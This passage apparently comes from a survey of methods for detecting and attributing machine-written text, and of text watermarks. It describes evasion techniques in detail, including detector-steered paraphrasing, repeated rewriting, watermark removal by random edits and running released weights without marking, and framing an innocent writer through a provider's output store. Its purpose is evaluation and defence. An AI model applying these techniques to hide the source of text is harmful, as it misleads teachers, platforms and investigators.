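Instructions about style have had less effect so far. Sun and colleagues told four open-weight models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%. Ko and colleagues used the system prompt to tell each model to write as a patent specialist or as a member of an online question-and-answer community. That change and the new subjects together lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points when the model versions stayed the same. None of these instructions was to imitate a particular writer's style, which would probably change the text more.

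Models from the same family are harder to tell apart than models from different families. Sun and colleagues identified which of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 wrote a text 59.8% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were especially similar, and a classifier choosing between just those two was right 63% of the time. Some models in the same family are still easy to distinguish. Modarres and colleagues could separate two releases of Mistral Small 94% of the time, but the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 61% of the time. The evidence may therefore be strong enough to name the family but not the particular model.

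Classifiers also lose much of their accuracy when they are trained in one language and tested in another. Using their combined features minus the word counts, Modarres and colleagues got 39% when training on English and testing on Chinese, and 20% when training on Persian and testing on English. Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on book-length texts in six languages in *MultiGhostBench*. A multilingual neural network transferred best, while classifiers based on word patterns scored close to zero in most language pairs.

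Mixed human and machine writing is even harder to attribute. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on news articles from seven small open-weight models. It was right 99.8% of the time when a model had written the whole article, but only 41.9% of the time when the model had revised and continued a human text. The other methods did worse, at 32% or less. These figures are only a rough guide to the reverse case, where a student edits a model's draft, but they suggest that a few paragraphs of mixed writing are weak evidence for any particular model.

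### When the true source is not on the list

All these attribution figures are for closed-set tests. If the true source is missing from the list, the classifier still names one of the candidates, and can do so with high confidence. Classifiers commonly turn their scores into percentages with softmax. Suppose a text gets a score of 1 for GPT, −3 for Claude, −3 for Gemini and −4 for Llama. Softmax gives GPT 96%. If every score were ten points lower, GPT would still get 96%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The percentage therefore measures how much better GPT fits than the other three, and it can be high even when GPT fits poorly.

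Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to name the model that wrote a text, leaving one model at a time out of the training data. When they left out Grok-2, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues describe conclusions from this kind of comparison as probabilistic and contrast them with watermarks, which someone with the secret key can check.

Open-set methods usually set a confidence threshold and decline to name a model below it. Shetty and colleagues tested this with books from ten models, averaging 49,000 words each. They chose each method's threshold using a few extra books from known models, then left out one model at a time and checked whether the method declined to name a source for that model's books. They scored the results with an F-measure that gives every model equal weight. Declining to name a source for a known model's book counted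 as a miss.

Six of the methods scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on new books by known models, but between 0.28 and 0.58 on books by the missing model, even with a whole book to work with. Two versions of TRACE rejected every book by ten human authors, so they recognised human writing much more reliably than the writing of an unfamiliar model.

A higher threshold would reject more texts by unfamiliar models, but it would also miss more texts by known ones. More training data doesn't reliably help. Greco and colleagues found that their multilingual neural network became worse at handling unseen models in Italian, Chinese and English when they trained it on more books. They suggest that it became overconfident. A simpler classifier based on word patterns improved and was the best in five of the six languages. But in Shetty and colleagues' English-only test, the same type of classifier scored just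 0.28, and its results varied widely between repeated runs.

Another approach is to reject a text if no candidate fits it well. In a version of ATLAS trained only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, Ko and colleagues rejected a text if none of the three adapted versions predicted it better than the unadapted model did. This rejected 68% of texts from Falcon3-7B and 75% from Granite-3.0-8B, two small open-weight models whose writing was unlike that of any candidate. But it rejected only 0.2% of texts from xAI's Grok-4.7, which wrote like GPT, and ATLAS attributed 92% of Grok's texts to GPT.

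## What paraphrasing does to text attribution

An evader can hide which model wrote a text by asking another model to reword it. This is easy, and the evader doesn't need to know how the investigator's test works. A developer can do the same to a teacher model's answers before training a student model on them. Researchers have studied paraphrasing closely since 2023, but most have asked whether detectors can still identify the text as machine-written. There is much less evidence on whether investigators can still identify the model that wrote the original.

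### How a rewrite replaces the evidence

Suppose that model M writes an answer $x$, and the evader gives it to a paraphraser P, which produces a new text $y$. The probability of $y$ is

$$p_P(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

All the probabilities in this formula come from P, so M affects the result only through M's draft, $x$, which supplies the facts, the order of the points and any wording that P copies. If M is GPT-4o, its draft may begin with "certainly" and introduce examples with "such as". P may keep the examples but reword them. A classifier that relies on word frequencies will then mostly detect P's word choices. It may attribute the text to P or, if P isn't on the list of candidates, to the candidate whose writing is most like P's.

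How much of the original wording survives depends on the paraphraser. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used one, DIPPER. The researchers trained it on pairs of English translations of the same novels to teach it to reword text without changing the meaning. It rewrites whole paragraphs, and the user can set how much it changes the vocabulary and the order.

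Paraphrasing weakens attribution but doesn't always defeat it. The classifier of Modarres and colleagues still did much better than chance on full answers that another model had paraphrased. Sun and colleagues found that differences between their five chat models persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the answers. They took this as a sign that models differ in what they say as well as in how they word it.

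### Rewriting the human texts too

Most studies of paraphrasing rewrite only the machine-written texts and compare them with untouched human writing. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) altered both the human and the machine-written texts. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine-written documents from each of two public collections and ran nine detectors on the originals and the altered versions. All their figures measure detection of machine text.

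When DIPPER paraphrased only the machine texts, five of the nine detectors seemed to improve. The AUROC of Binoculars, for example, rose from 0.85 to 0.93. But it was only 0.81 when DIPPER paraphrased the human texts too, because paraphrasing made them look more machine-like. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of unparaphrased human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human texts. People who run their own essays through a rewriting tool therefore face a much higher risk of a false accusation.

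The apparent improvement would not have helped an investigator who needs a low false positive rate. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 74% of the machine texts before paraphrasing and 68% afterwards, and the other eight detectors also caught fewer. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the scores of machine texts more uniform. This can raise AUROC while leaving fewer texts with the very high scores needed for an accusation.

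Shill and Nandi also tested paraphrasing as a defence, where the investigator paraphrases every document before scoring it. An evader can tailor a text to fool a detector, but can't control how the investigator's paraphraser will reword it. They made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine-written documents. The average score from the detector Fast-DetectGPT fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human ones. The gap between the two groups shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, and the detector became worse at telling them apart, with AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.81. When an evader had already paraphrased the machine texts, the defence lowered AUROC from 0.96 to 0.77.

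The defence failed because the paraphraser rewrote both groups in its own wording. But an AUROC of 0.81 is well above chance, so some trace of the originals remained. We can't tell from the experiment whether that trace would be enough to pick out one model from several.

### One rewrite, several rewrites and steered rewrites

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues found that a single rewrite with DIPPER cut the share of GPT-2 texts caught by the detector DetectGPT from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a false positive rate of 1%. The small loss that Shill and Nandi measured for Binoculars suggests that casual paraphrasing is much less effective against some newer detectors.

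An evader can paraphrase the text repeatedly, or use a detector to steer the paraphrase. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods. In its steered version, a small Llama model proposes up to 50 candidates for each next token. A detector scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the software keeps the candidate whose text scores as most human. The evader's detector doesn't have to be the one the investigator uses.

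Cheng and colleagues used OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large detector as one of their guides. The table shows what share of the machine-written texts each of six detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate, based on 2,000 machine-written and 2,000 human texts.

| Detector | No rewrite | One rewrite | Three rewrites | Steered rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 14.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 0.3% |
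| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% |

Three rewrites were only slightly more effective than one, while steering had a large effect even on the five detectors that had not guided it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors learn to recognize human writing in similar ways, so a text that evades one tends to evade the others. Steering also did little harm to the quality of the text, which GPT-4o rated at 4.48 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.75 for a single ordinary rewrite and 4.26 for three.

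Most of these detectors caught few texts even before rewriting, so the drop for MAGE is the most informative result. MAGE also had an advantage because its developers had trained it on the collection that supplied the test texts. Steered rewriting also weakened both watermark detectors in the study. An evader could presumably use an attribution classifier as the guide and choose wording that the classifier attributes to a different model, but Cheng and colleagues tested only detectors.

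Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, came closer to testing whether detectors can identify a text's origin. They tried 11 detectors on tasks built from about 16,000 short human texts and machine-written and paraphrased versions. One task was ordinary detection, and another used machine-written texts that a model had paraphrased three times. In a third, a model had paraphrased every text, and the detector had to tell whether a human or a machine wrote the original.

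The best detector was RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser. Judging one text at a time, it had an AUROC of 0.79 on ordinary detection and 0.80 on machine texts paraphrased three times, but only 0.63 on identifying what the original had been. Repeated paraphrasing left the text looking machine-written but hid much of the evidence of its origin. Identifying which of several models wrote a text would probably be harder still, since models write more like each other than like people.

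Most of the other detectors were close to chance even on unparaphrased texts, so their failure on the harder tasks is little evidence of what paraphrasing does. RADAR reached an AUROC of 0.80, but it caught only about 6% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, so its results would not support an accusation.

Some detectors do much better after a single rewrite. Chen and Khisti's method, which looks at how surprising and predictable tokens follow one another, had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95 on unaltered texts. On texts from the same collection, the AUROC rose above 0.99 after both the human and the machine texts were edited for fluency, translated into another language and back, or paraphrased with DIPPER. Fast-DetectGPT also did better on the rewritten texts. The rewritten test set was probably easier for some other reason, so the result is weak evidence that Chen and Khisti's method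 resists paraphrasing.

### A limit on every test

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to any detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions of text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

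A test flags some set of texts. Its true positive rate is the probability of that set under one distribution, and its false positive rate is the probability of the same set under the other. The first can therefore exceed the second by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. If $f$ is the false positive rate, the area under the best possible curve is

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(f + \text{TV},\, 1)\, df = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

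If TV is 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test can catch at most 21% of real cases. Catching 90% of them at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues were comparing human and machine writing, but the bound holds for any two distributions, such as the writing of GPT and of Claude after the same paraphraser has reworded both. Rewording both can't increase the distance between them, because any test that separates the reworded texts also works on the originals if an investigator rewords them first. The best possible detector therefore can't do better on the reworded texts than on the originals, though a particular detector may.

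To apply the bound to a real case, an investigator has to estimate TV, which Sadasivan and colleagues say is extremely difficult to do from a limited number of texts. Their estimates for GPT-2 models of different sizes suggest that larger models write text closer to human writing, but they don't show that any particular paraphraser lowers TV to 0.2.

### Collecting more texts

The bound applies to one decision about one sample. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator who has many texts from the same source can combine them. As long as the two distributions differ at all, the distance between collections of $n$ texts approaches 1 as $n$ grows. To reach an AUROC of $A$, the number of texts needed is roughly proportional to

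$$\frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A}$$

so halving TV makes the task about four times as demanding.

For example, suppose a trait appears in 60% of one model's texts and 40% of another's, and the models don't otherwise differ. TV is then 0.2. An investigator who has one text and guesses from the trait will be right 60% of the time. An investigator who has several texts from the same model can go by whether most of them have the trait, and will be right about 85% of the time with 25 texts and about 98% of the time with 101.

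This calculation assumes that the texts are independent and all come from one source. Chakraborty and colleagues show that more texts are needed when they are related, as the paragraphs of one essay usually are. The single-source assumption fails when someone writes some posts alone and uses two models for the rest.

Their experiments, mostly with older models, support the general idea. Giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still improved as the texts got longer.

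If one paraphraser has reworded every text, a larger collection will show the paraphraser's habits more clearly. To identify the model that wrote the originals, the investigator needs comparison texts from each candidate model that have been through the same paraphraser or a similar one. An investigator who uses the candidates' ordinary writing instead may become more confident in the wrong model as the collection grows.

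Investigators often have many texts to work with when they investigate an account or a person. A social media platform keeps a user's posts, a school may keep a student's earlier essays, and conference organisers can pool all the reviews by one reviewer. Someone investigating a chatbot can usually ask it for more answers. But an investigator who has only a single anonymous letter, leaked memo or job application has no other texts to combine it with.

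### Style that survives evasion

Another reply to the pessimistic view is that evaders remove the wrong traits. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews tested this in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) with StyleDetect, a detector that compares a disputed text with 100 examples of machine writing. It is built on a neural network for matching texts by the same human author.

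The researchers first trained language models to fool a detector. Each model wrote pairs of texts, and further training made it more likely to write like the one the detector scored as more human. Training against Fast-DetectGPT lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, but lowered StyleDetect's only from 0.97 to 0.96. Training against StyleDetect itself lowered its AUROC by at most 0.01. Across all the evasion methods, including several kinds of paraphrasing, the average AUROC was 0.95 for StyleDetect, 0.70 for Binoculars and 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT.

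StyleDetect had an advantage because it had 100 examples from the original model and the other two detectors had none. To check how much this mattered, Rivera Soto and colleagues gave the same examples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style. It averaged only 0.73, so most of StyleDetect's success came from style.

These figures also measure detection, and the surviving style may not be specific to one model. StyleDetect still worked when its examples came from models other than the one that wrote the text. StyleDetect's AUROC was 0.98 before GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the texts and 0.99 after. If it had relied on features specific to the original model, paraphrasing by another model should have lowered the score. GPT-4o-mini had written some of the originals, so the test isn't clean, but it suggests that StyleDetect mostly detects stylistic features that many models share.

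Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a paraphraser that could beat StyleDetect. They gave it 16 texts by a particular person and trained it both to copy that person's style and to avoid detection. One of its product reviews misspelled "consistency" as "consistancy". All nine detectors they tried did poorly when they had only one text to judge. The paraphraser takes about 5.6 seconds per text, compared with 1.25 for DIPPER, and the evader has to find suitable human examples.

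Combining texts helped here too, though the number needed varied widely. Reddit comments by this paraphraser remained hard to detect in groups of up to 50, or about 2,900 tokens in total. Five texts were enough for blog posts, which are more formal than the Reddit comments used for training.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on meaning rather than style. The provider of a model stores every answer it generates. When someone submits a disputed text, the provider searches the store for the answer closest in meaning and reports a match if the two are similar enough. A paraphrase changes the words but has to keep most of the meaning to be useful to the evader.

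Krishna and colleagues tested this with a store of 15 million outputs. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased continuations of book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style texts. They argue that the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues doesn't limit this method, because the method searches a record of what the model wrote and would work equally well if the model wrote exactly like a person.

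Unlike the detectors, this search supports a claim about a particular source, since a match points to an answer that the provider's own model gave. However, the 1% false positive rate is for human writing. Another model's answer to the same question might have the same meaning, and an investigator who wants to name the source needs to know how often that happens. A larger store is also more likely to contain an answer that resembles, by chance, a text the model didn't write, so a large provider would need a stricter threshold and would miss more paraphrases.

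Sadasivan and colleagues later found two weaknesses. The first is repeated paraphrasing. In a test with 1,000 stored outputs, the search still found almost all of them after one DIPPER rewrite, but fewer than about 60% after five. Repetition helped the evader much more against this search than against the detectors that Cheng and colleagues tested, probably because each rewrite moves the meaning a little further from the original. It also made the texts less accurate. Human raters gave 61% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content after five rewrites, compared with 70% after one.

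The second weakness is that someone can use the store to frame an innocent writer. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay. The provider stores the paraphrase, so a later search with the student's essay finds a match. This worked every time in their experiment. The same thing could happen by accident to a student who asks a model to polish an essay and then hands in the original. A provider that also kept the prompts could see that the essay came first, but it would then store even more of its users' private material, which is already one of the main objections to the method.

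The search also covers only text generated through the provider's own service. If the evader ran an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider has a copy of the answer.

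## Using watermarks as evidence of origin

A provider can make its model's text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers can't see the pattern, but anyone with the provider's secret key can test for it and calculate how often it would appear by chance, without needing writing samples from every other model. But rewriting the text also weakens this evidence, and a lot of machine-written text has no watermark.

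### The green-list watermark

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. Each time the model is about to produce a token, the software takes these steps:

1. It combines the secret key with the preceding token or tokens to get a number that looks random. The same key and tokens always give the same number.
2. It uses that number to select a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, for example a quarter. These tokens are the green list for this position.
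3. It adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, then draws a token as usual.

Suppose the green tokens have a combined probability of 25% before the change. With $\delta = 1$, this rises to 48%. But if a token that isn't green starts at 99%, its probability falls only to 97%. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between several reasonable words.

To test a disputed text, the key holder works out the green list at each position and counts the hits, the tokens that are on their lists. This doesn't require the prompt or the model. In a text of $T$ tokens by someone without the key, about $\gamma T$ should be hits. The z-score of the actual count is then:

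$$z = \frac{\text{hits} - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

For $T = 200$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, a writer without the key would get 50 hits on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the text has 90 hits, $z$ is 6.5, and fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high. If a paraphrase leaves only 60 hits, $z$ is 1.6. About one unmarked text in 20 would score at least that high, so 60 hits is too weak a result to support an accusation. A false positive rate of 1% would require about 65 hits.

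Replacing one token can disrupt several positions, because each green list depends on the preceding tokens. If each list depends on the last four tokens, a replacement also changes the next four lists. After an evader replaces a random 10% of the tokens, 59% of positions still have both their original token and their original list ($0.9^5$). If the evader replaces 25%, that falls to 24%. The other positions produce hits only at the chance rate.

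Any remaining signal adds up over longer texts. Sixteen paraphrases like the one above, with 960 hits in 3,200 tokens together, would bring $z$ back to 6.5 if the investigator knew that they all had the same source. According to Adobe Experience League, a software company's user site, later work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that the watermark could survive paraphrasing by people and machines, but that confident detection sometimes needed much more text.

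### How SynthID-Text differs

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. Its method, tournament sampling, changes how the software randomly draws each token, without adding anything to the model's logits. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them off in knockout rounds. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate a score, such as 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, with ties broken at random.

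Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the weather that could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose there are two candidates and one round, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. "Overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. Different preceding words may reverse the scores, which lowers its probability to 25%. Averaged over many contexts, its probability stays at 50%.

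The key holder looks for words with high scores. Averaged over all the ways the key could score the two words in this example, the chosen word has a 62.5% chance of scoring 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. More rounds provide more evidence. If the model is certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same and the draw provides no evidence. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next.

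This design is meant to avoid the bias that a green list introduces. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no significant difference. But a scheme that leaves the average probabilities unchanged can still make answers repetitive. In some schemes, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so asking the same question again may produce the same answer.

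Newer methods try to limit this repetition. OpenAI's textGrain caps how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up, according to 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, describes a method that randomly chooses one of several hidden sets of keys for each request.

### Identifying a particular model or user

A provider can also use watermarks to find out which of its models or customers produced a text. The simplest way is to give each one a separate key and test the text with every key. Testing more keys requires stronger evidence, because each one adds another chance of a false match. With a million keys, the 200-token text with 90 hits would still be convincing, since the chance that even one wrong key would match as well is below 1 in 1,000. But if editing had reduced the count to 75 hits, about 60 wrong keys would match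 at least as well by chance.

A multi-bit watermark encodes a number in the text. Twenty bits can give about a million users different numbers. A key assigns each position in the text to one of the bits, and the value of that bit determines which words the software favours there. The key holder recovers each bit by checking whether the words favoured for 0 or for 1 appear more often at its positions. With 20 bits, a 200-token text has only about 10 tokens for each bit, so a short or edited text could easily point to the wrong user.

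Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the chat. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, writes that OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. An investigator would need other records to connect a text to an account.

### Who watermarks text, and what the law requires

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* still listed OpenAI's text watermark as an unreleased research project. Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. The table shows what the three companies had introduced or announced by the end of 2026.

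| Provider | Method | Text covered |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Claude models launched from 2 August 2026, worldwide, including through the API; older models to follow |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU by default; some API models anywhere, if the customer switches it on |

Few outsiders can test for these marks. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations apply to use its detector. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection API, and it promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to help third parties detect its marks.

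The main legal reason for these changes is Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that a machine produced or altered it. The requirement applies wherever marking is technically feasible, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Very short text is exempt, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Models already on the market have a transition period.

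The Act also exempts text that a model only proofread, but Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can cover it anyway. A separate rule requires labels on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, though CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, notes an exception for text that has had genuine human review. A news article written entirely by a model and reviewed by a person could therefore contain a hidden watermark but have no label for readers.

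Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all agreed to the EU rules. An accompanying Code of Practice, with about 190 signatories, calls for marks that are hard to separate from the content. A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed marking techniques partly on their resistance to editing and forgery. CEPA reports that the United States has no federal watermarking requirement and that California's law covers images, video and audio but not text, while China also requires visible labels.

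The EU requirement is to show that a machine was involved, and identifying the model is a side effect of each provider using its own key. The Commission's study also considered whether one detector could work across all providers. Such a detector would help a teacher who only wants to know whether a student used AI, but establishing provenance would still require knowing whose key matched.

### Switching the watermark off

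The green-list and SynthID-Text methods add the watermark in the software that draws each token. Anyone who downloads a model's released weights, or steals them, can run the model with ordinary software that adds no watermark, without having to find the key or rewrite any text.

Developers can get around this by training the watermark into the weights. Xu and colleagues still class these methods as text watermarks, because they are meant to trace the text a model produces. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) presents one such method, Watermarking of Experts (WoE), for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. The owner secretly selects three experts and trains them to favour words on a green list. To check a disputed text, the owner runs it through a copy of the model, finds the positions where those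 experts were active and counts the green words that follow.

te Lintelo and colleagues tested this on eight models. From 300 tokens of text, the method caught 92.5% of marked texts on average at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. With 100 tokens, it caught only about half of the texts from the two models they studied most closely, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The watermark lowered average scores on five standard benchmarks by 0.4 percentage points.

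A thief can weaken this watermark by training the model further. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text, the test still detected the watermark in 60.4% of OLMoE's texts and 65.5% of DeepSeek's, while detection of two earlier weight-based watermarks fell to between 17% and 39%. Models trained on a marked model's outputs also inherited the watermark. But someone with an unmarked copy of the model could compare the weights and find the altered experts, so the method is unsuitable for a developer who has already released an unmarked version.

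### How much survives rewriting

OpenAI has published figures for textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less choice of words. 樊 reports that detection in 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. Such a text has about 300 words, so an evader would have to change only about 75 of them to reach 25%.

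Mistral reports that Keyrings detected 91% to 95% of watermarked 256-token responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. It outperformed textGrain and SynthID-Text when the researchers tuned the methods to reduce the variety of answers by similar amounts. In OpenAI's earlier tests, textGrain matched or beat the other methods. These comparisons are weak evidence of which watermark would best survive a determined evader, because a method that does well on unedited text may not do well after the text is rewritten.

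te Lintelo and colleagues did test full paraphrases of their marked texts, written by the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The true positive rate fell to 34.9% for OLMoE and 57.0% for DeepSeek. The paraphrases stayed much closer in meaning to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt would have. The researchers also paraphrased innocent texts, and the test wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of them. Paraphrasing greatly increased the detector Binoculars' false alarms on human writing, but it has no such effect here, because a paraphraser without the key has no reason to favour green words.

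At those rates, a match on a paraphrased text is still useful evidence, because it is about 35 times as likely for a marked OLMoE text as for an unmarked one, and about 50 times as likely for a marked DeepSeek text.

The false positive rate depended on how the researchers set the threshold. When they set it using only unmarked OLMoE output, the test wrongly flagged 4.7% of human texts. They therefore also calculated thresholds from human writing, another model family's text and text from an innocent fine-tuned model, and used the strictest of the four. Even then, the test wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of innocent texts generated by always choosing the most likely token. The researchers could not have found these errors from the z-score formula alone.

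### Why no watermark can resist every evader

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under certain assumptions an evader can remove any watermark without making the text worse. The evader must be able to do two things:

- **Judge quality:** tell whether an edited text is still as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
- **Make small changes:** produce random edits that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that can eventually lead from one good answer to almost any other.

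The evader makes a small random edit and keeps it only if the text is still at least as good as the original. After many repetitions, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers. A test with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of those answers, so it will probably not flag the final text. The evader doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

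Someone hiding the source of a text doesn't have to keep its original meaning. A student, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade. Changing the meaning gives the evader more freedom than paraphrasing does, and would probably also make the original harder to find in a provider's stored outputs.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on text from Llama 2 7B. A small language model replaced short stretches of text, and GPT-3.5 or a model trained to score answers judged the results. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark, and also fell below the 5% significance threshold for two other schemes. GPT-4 compared the edited texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, and gave average scores between −0.07 and −0.09. These scores cover only texts where the attack succeeded.

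The proof also applies to an evader whose own model is weaker than the source, as long as both assumptions hold. A small model was able to make the small changes in the experiment. Judging quality is harder, because the judge must recognise differences up to the level of the source model's answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually easier than writing one, and that the evader could ask the watermarked model to check. However, that would leave the provider with a record of many nearly identical texts.

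The effect of a weak judge depends on the text. A small model can probably tell whether a product review still reads well after an edit, but it may miss a new mistake in a legal argument or a mathematical proof. The evader might then remove the watermark but lose some of the quality that made the stronger model worth using. Many evaders would accept a small loss. The blogger Goedecke argues that even a relatively weak unwatermarked model can remove a watermark by paraphrasing the text.

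Neither experiment shows how well an evader with a small model could preserve the quality of a much stronger model's best work. GPT-3.5 was more capable than Llama 2 7B, whose answers it judged. In the WoE study, the paraphraser was at least comparable to the small models whose text it rewrote.

Zhang and colleagues expect evasion to become easier as models improve. Users will be able to add more conditions to a request, and with enough conditions there may be only one good answer, which leaves no free choices for a watermark to use. Their proof allows for watermarks that survive copying and light editing, which can still catch people who make little effort to hide the source.

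### Interpreting a match or a missing watermark

A match shows that the provider's model was probably involved, but not that it supplied the ideas. If someone writes an essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the whole translation is watermarked. Anthropic also says that its test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Someone who has learned to imitate the watermark's pattern can also forge a match.

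A missing watermark is much harder to interpret. The text may come from an older model, a ChatGPT user outside the EU or an API customer who left watermarking off. It may also be too short, too factual or too heavily edited to carry a detectable watermark. OpenAI gives similar reasons why its tools may find no signal in an image or audio file that its models produced.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a paraphrased text came from the watermarked version of OLMoE. The test misses the watermark in 65% of such texts and finds none in about 99% of texts from other sources. If the test finds no watermark, the probability that the text came from OLMoE falls only to about 40%. It falls even less if the writer might have used a version without the watermark.

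The same calculation would lower the probability from 50% to about 5% for an unedited 400-token psychology passage from a service that always used textGrain. The investigator could rely on that result only if they knew that the watermark was on and that nobody had changed the text.

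## Identifying the model behind an online service

Someone investigating an online service can choose the prompts, repeat them as often as the budget allows, and send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model. They don't need a watermark or the service's weights, but they have to decide which of two questions they want to answer.

A customer usually wants to test the service claim, that the service is running exactly model M. A developer who suspects copying wants to test the lineage claim, that the service's model was derived from M. If the service runs a fine-tuned copy of M, the service claim is false but the lineage claim is true, so a test designed for one can mislead on the other. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, introduced a benchmark for the lineage claim called LeaFBench.

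### Questions that tell models apart

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4 and that SOLAR, from the Korean company Upstage, gave its name as GPT-3. Such mistakes usually come from training on other models' outputs. A host can also put a false name in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's question.

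LLMmap uses questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way under any system prompt or sampling settings. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidate questions and repeatedly added the one that most improved accuracy, stopping at eight. One is how to build a bomb, chosen because models word their refusals differently. Another is the size of the training data, which models tend to make up. A third is a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. A small neural network identifies the model from the eight answers.

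The network learned from 42 models, each running under 75 different configurations. In tests with new system prompts and settings, it identified the right model 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only three questions. An investigator can add a model without retraining the network by storing a signature computed from the model's answers. Accuracy on models added this way was 81.2%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

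### Comparing distributions of answers

LLMmap finds the closest match on a list of known models. An investigator can check whether a service is running exactly M by comparing the service's answers with M's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test, a standard way to check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

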